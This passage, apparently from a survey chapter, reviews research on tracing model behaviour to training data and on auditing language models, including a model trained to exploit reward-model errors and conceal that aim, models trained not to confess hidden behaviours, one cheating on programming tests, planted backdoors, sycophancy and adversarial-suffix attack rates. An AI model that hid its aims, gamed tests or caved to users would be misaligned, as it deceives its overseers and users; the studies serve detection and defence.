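BM25's best and worst results both come from comparing the two sentences. When they differ only in "himself" and "herself", BM25 favours training sentences containing "himself". When they are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the comparison cancels out "Paris", so any sentence about France scores well. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers used only the correct sentence to rank training sentences. Two earlier studies they cite also found BM25 better than gradient methods at finding text that supports a fact. The table is therefore weak evidence that influence functions are better for tracing facts.

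Outside such an experiment, people often have no incorrect sentence to compare with the correct one. For "there are few", questions and facts, ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well as comparing the two. For "himself" and "anymore", the influence methods needed the comparison.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn to match "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For facts from Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of these may have made the answer more likely, since a model can learn to favour a name simply because it is common.

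Others look like side effects of the method. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length so that extreme ones would not dominate, and they think this gave too much weight to single words in very short texts.

The experiment shows that influence functions can find responsible text, at least in small models. It does not test whether removing the ten highest-ranked sentences would change the output, because the filtered models were trained without the whole group. Even removing the whole group affected few facts. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, only 261 were recalled by the full model but not by the filtered one. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the 261.

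### Documents that resemble an answer without supporting it

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how easily text similarity can mislead a search for sources. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, so no other training data could contain the facts. They paired each article with a look-alike that kept its topic, title and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer questions about it. They trained nine open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on this collection and asked them questions about the articles.

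The task was to find the source of each answer. A method succeeded if the original article or a faithful rewording was among its ten highest-ranked documents. The best of 11 methods based on word overlap or text embeddings succeeded 37.3% of the time on average. Combining text embeddings with information from the model's activations raised this to 42.3%. A ranking model trained on other articles, with the look-alikes as examples to reject, reached 52.2%. These averages include questions that the researchers had disguised, for example by adding irrelevant text or replacing words.

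Similarity is thus a poor guide to the source when several documents cover the same subject, because the important fact may take up only a few words. Even the best method missed the source almost half the time, although the collection was far smaller than a real training set. The study also defines a source as a document that contains the answer. An auditor may want to find such documents, but they are not necessarily the ones whose removal would change the model's answer.

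### Choosing which behaviour to explain

Attribution methods can disagree because some are inaccurate or because they measure different effects. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, from September 2026, separates these two causes. It defines an influence score by three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to a training example, and the way the model then trains.

The paper first tests a simple classifier of clothing images, for which the effects can be calculated exactly. Ranking training examples by their effect on the loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the score for a class. Changing the type of training mattered even more. The effects of one extra training step were almost uncorrelated with the effects that influence functions describe, where the model settles into a new minimum. Gradient similarity and influence functions would therefore disagree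 even if both were calculated exactly. The ten birds show a mild version of the same difference.

In a more realistic test, the researchers gave a fifth of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and looked for the examples that most harmed predictions on correctly labelled images. Average precision measures how well a ranking places mislabelled images ahead of correctly labelled ones, and a random order scores about 0.2.

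| Method | Effect on loss | Effect on score for correct class | Effect on lead over next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| TracIn | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Influence functions | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

No definition of the behaviour was best for every method. TracIn looked worse than influence functions when the behaviour was defined as the loss, the usual default, but better when it was defined as the score for the correct class. Removing the tenth of the training data that TracIn ranked as most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the class score, but by only 1.1 with the loss.

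Hidden-state similarity scored 0.22, barely better than chance, although hidden states did well in the 2024 study. The two results are consistent because hidden states encode what an image looks like but not its label. They help to find examples of the same kind, but are almost useless for telling which of those examples have the wrong label.

For language models, the behaviour is harder to define because a response contains many words. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on science questions with answers and explanations. Some training examples had a wrong answer, and others had an explanation that belonged to a different question. Average precision for finding the wrong answers was between 0.64 and 0.94 when the methods measured the effect on the answer alone, but between 0.11 and 0.13 when they measured the effect on the explanation. For finding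 mismatched explanations, measuring the effect on the explanation worked better. Gradient similarity scored 0.60 that way, compared with 0.24 when it measured the effect on the answer's lead over the alternatives.

Using the loss on the whole response blurs this distinction. If a response has 50 tokens and only one of them gives the answer, that token has a fiftieth of the weight in the average loss, and the ranking mostly reflects the other 49. Someone tracing a wrong answer should therefore rank training examples by their effect on the answer itself, then remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain to see whether the error goes away. In a test of this method on a planted backdoor, removing the top tenth of examples cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

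## Auditing language models for unwanted behaviour

An auditor of a language model looks for behaviour that its developers did not want, and for the cause. Training data attribution requires a known output, but an auditor may have only a few odd answers with no obvious connection, and may not have the training data at all.

### A hidden aim and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic test of whether auditors could find a fault that other researchers had built into a model. Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second model that scores responses roughly as human judges would. To create the fault, the researchers generated documents about 52 invented errors of reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic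 model, on these documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.

The model also exploited the other five errors, as well as new ones described only in a prompt. It therefore behaved as if its aim were to get high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's behaviour to reward-model errors and list more than 90% of those errors. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. Some used prefilling, writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

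| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Hours with someone working | Total researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilling and sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Did not find it | over 14 | over 70 |

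Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Team 3 never used the weights, so the main difference in access between these two teams was the training data. But the teams also differed in size and experience, and a single game with four teams cannot show how much the data mattered.

### What searching the data contributed

The first three teams received 4.5 million pieces of text, of which about 450 (0.01%) were planted documents. Finding one of these was the decisive step, because the team then learned about reward-model errors and could find the rest by searching the data or asking the model.

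Team 3 used prefilling to make the model mention reward models and an Oxford study of their errors. It planned to search the data for those words, but first it searched for "Carlos Mendoza", an invented person it had noticed in another training example. That search led to a planted document because the models that generated the data tended to reuse names. Marks and colleagues think the planned search would have worked immediately.

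In further searches after the auditing game, keywords such as "AI model" and "concerning behavior" found planted documents, but an auditor might not think to use them. Combinations of keywords that described a particular error usually failed. Searching by text embeddings worked better, and a description such as "recommending popular movies" often found planted documents.

Embedding search could also have replaced Team 1's method. Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors," which activated a feature related to reward-model errors. The training texts that activated this feature most were planted documents. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that an embedding search for nearly the same sentence was equally effective.

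But the search fails if the auditor starts from the behaviour itself. When the query is an omelette recipe with chocolate, the nearest documents are other recipes, but the model added the chocolate because of a set of documents about AI, which do not resemble a recipe. The sparse autoencoder did better here, because some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward-model errors. Anthropic switched these features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

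### Which bad advice does the most harm

Gradient-based attribution can, in principle, connect a behaviour to training examples that look nothing like it. A good test is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad career advice, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions about other subjects, ten times each, and had another language model judge the answers. To define the behaviour for the influence function, they compared more and less harmful answers to the same question. This cancels out much of what all the answers have in common, such as being in English.

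They removed a fifth of the training examples in several ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

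WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses, correctly labelled all the advice as harmful, but its scores poorly predicted which examples did the most damage. When half of the training data was good advice, its scores became useful for filtering. They separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions. A text classifier may therefore be enough to find bad examples, while influence scores add information about which of them do the most damage.

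Removing the most influential fifth of the data would be a weak repair, because the resulting model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on small selections. One selection of 5% of the data led to misaligned answers about 60% of the time, and another led to only 20%. Part of the difference may come from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential fifth, the model also gave bad career advice less often, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

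The researchers could not fully explain why some examples mattered more than others. Influential advice tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but selecting examples by these qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence.

### Using one model's scores for another

Influence scores would take less compute if auditors could calculate them on a small model and use them for a large one. For bad advice about cars, rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from repeated training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from other models still helped to filter Olmo's training data, but usually less than Olmo's own scores did.

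Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had more success with a broader data set in *Follow the Gradient*. Using a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they compared the gradients of 939,343 ordinary fine-tuning examples with those of unsafe responses. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients matched best and trained three other models on the rest. The table shows the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request.

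| Model | All the data | Filtered by a language model judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Scores on tests of general ability changed little. The results may differ because a large mixture contains many kinds of examples, and different models can identify the same kinds as weakening safety while ranking thousands of similar pieces of bad advice differently.

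Reddy and colleagues also tested models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They checked whether the gradients of the insecure examples were closer to those of the harmful answers than the gradients of matched secure code were. The link between insecure code and harmful answers was clear in a Mistral model (AUROC 0.865) but faint in a Qwen model (0.604).

### Scoring data against a concept

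Ordinary influence functions explain particular answers, which contain much besides the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's answer that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and freedom of speech. Influence functions linked this answer to training texts about legal terms and tax relief.

Concept Influence replaces the answer with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". With a(x) for the activations on a test input x, the size of the concept in the model's response is v · a(x). The score of a training example z is then

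∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

up to a sign. This is the usual influence function with the concept's activation in place of the loss on an answer. The score estimates how much training on z strengthens the concept.

This takes as long to compute as ordinary influence, so Kowal and colleagues also derive two cheaper scores. If H is left out, the remaining formula contains a matrix that compares how the activations for x and z respond to changes in the weights, much as the tangent kernel does for outputs. Replacing this matrix with the identity removes x from the formula. A further approximation gives the projection difference:

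v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

This difference is large if the training response expresses the concept more strongly than the response the model would have given. The vector filter drops the second term and keeps only v · a(training response). Like hidden-state similarity, it can give a high score to a text even if the model has nothing left to learn from it.

The researchers tested the scores on four data sets, each half harmless and half harmful. In all four, Concept Influence best identified which examples to remove. Training on all the insecure-code data gave a model an "evil" score of about 1%, but *Concept Influence* reports about 10% after training on a selected subset. The scores that take less computation worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable for mathematics solutions with mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes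 failed completely.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, and about 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time needed to estimate H. The vector filter, the fastest method, also did best on a real dataset of volunteer-written conversations. Training on the full dataset raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. However, the "evil" score was low even with the full dataset, so this test left little room for improvement.

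### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor with copies of a model from before and after a training stage does not need to name a concept in advance. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used such copies to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one.

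After DPO, Olmo 2 often complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, although it had refused the same requests before DPO. For 150 such requests, the researchers subtracted the activations for the response before DPO from those for the response after DPO, then averaged the differences into one direction, the probe. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely these differences matched the probe's direction.

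In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected response refused. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern, which means that the data taught both compliance and refusal. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the training:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
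| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses | 84% |

Once the researchers had the probe, using it to rank all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe also reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number chosen by either other method, though the probe did not have this advantage at the smallest number they tried. Swapping the labels slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems.

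### Reinforcement learning and the size of the gradient

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own training data. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for whether attribution can find the responses from which a model learned a behaviour.

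Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A few ordinary training examples first linked the invented word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some responses containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the responses with the bonus and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect, so the responses with the bonus did contribute to the behaviour.

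The table shows what share of the highest-ranked responses had received the bonus, in three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the behaviour | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Ranking steps by gradient size (third row) did as well as or better than the methods in the first two rows in two of the three runs, even though gradient size contains no information about "QZXBT". The first two rows therefore don't by themselves show that those methods succeeded. Training compares responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing if they all receive the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. The methods had found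 the steps in which the model learned something, but among those steps they did no better than chance.

One reason is that all responses in a step shared a single gradient in this test, which made them indistinguishable. Nautiyal therefore also computed gradients for single responses and checked whether a response with "QZXBT" ranked above one without it. By then most responses contained the word, and those without it were unusual for the model. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned them worked at least as well as any gradient method in the comparison.

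After correcting for this, gradient similarity had an AUROC of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and gradient size had 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. With a new sample of responses from the second model, the AUROC for similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than chance. An auditor with only one run and one sample could have concluded either that similarity beats chance or that it doesn't.

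The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed towards the behaviour in all three runs, so the signal may get lost among the other words of a long response. The experiment used one small model and one planted word, and the single responses were new samples instead of the original training data. It gives good reason to compare any positive attribution result with gradient size and to repeat it across several runs, but it does not show that attribution must fail in reinforcement learning.

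### Behaviour without a small set of causes

In both the auditing game and BehaviorTrace, researchers planted a concentrated cause so that they could check the answers. Ordinary behaviour may have no such cause. Rosser and Lee compared the two situations using the same methods in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

For the planted case, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

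| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 25,000 ordinary examples and studied seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest for a behaviour mostly worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

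The exception was refusing harmful requests. Filtering out one kind of example reduced refusals, and adding examples of that kind to a data set about programming restored them.

Training on programming problems alone produced the other behaviours too, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of them at an earlier stage, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings them out. If so, the examples that taught the model these behaviours are missing from the data being searched. Their other explanation is that the cause is spread across all the fine-tuning data. They used a small sample and updated only part of the model's weights, so full training could give different results.

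*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of a cause spread over a whole data set. After DPO, Olmo 3 gave up a correct answer 32% of the time when the user objected, up from 12% before. Of the roughly 260,000 training pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model wrongly giving in.

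The researchers ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's probe method and found that removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked ones had little effect. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full increase. Most of the pairs were therefore replaceable, and no short list of examples could have explained the behaviour.

They found the cause by checking which model had written each response. In nearly half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the accepted response and a small one the rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised Olmo's rate to 35%, while swapping the accepted and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. In tests with 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the result well. When every example contributes a little to the behaviour,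 a record of where the data came from can be more useful than a ranking of the examples.

### Audits without the training data

The studies of Olmo and Tulu were possible because the developers published the training data and, in several cases, copies of the model from different stages of training. Few developers do this. Outside auditors of a commercial model may have only the access that Team 4 had, in which case they could not use even the probe or the projection difference, because both need the model's activations.

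*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that do not search the training data. It used 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours with one of four combinations of training methods. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

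| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without it, the agent often used the tools badly or not at all. The agent also struggled to interpret good evidence. For example, when it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about code.

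The best tools may partly make up for the missing data by getting the model to produce text like its training examples. When the model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Continuing plain text worked best on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, with a success rate of up to 86.6%. Models trained on example conversations were harder to audit. With the stronger of two methods for training them not to confess, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

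Tools that read or change activations helped with some models but overall did worse than the best prompting tools. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into ordinary sentences. They train two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the trained models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

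A description can be useful to the second model without being true. The descriptions sometimes included invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable. The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-written poem and adjusted the activation to match, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

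They gave this tool to AI agents investigating the model from the 2025 auditing game. The agents found the cause more often than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data. They still needed the model's activations, which Team 4 did not have.

Anthropic also used the descriptions to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it switched. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language.
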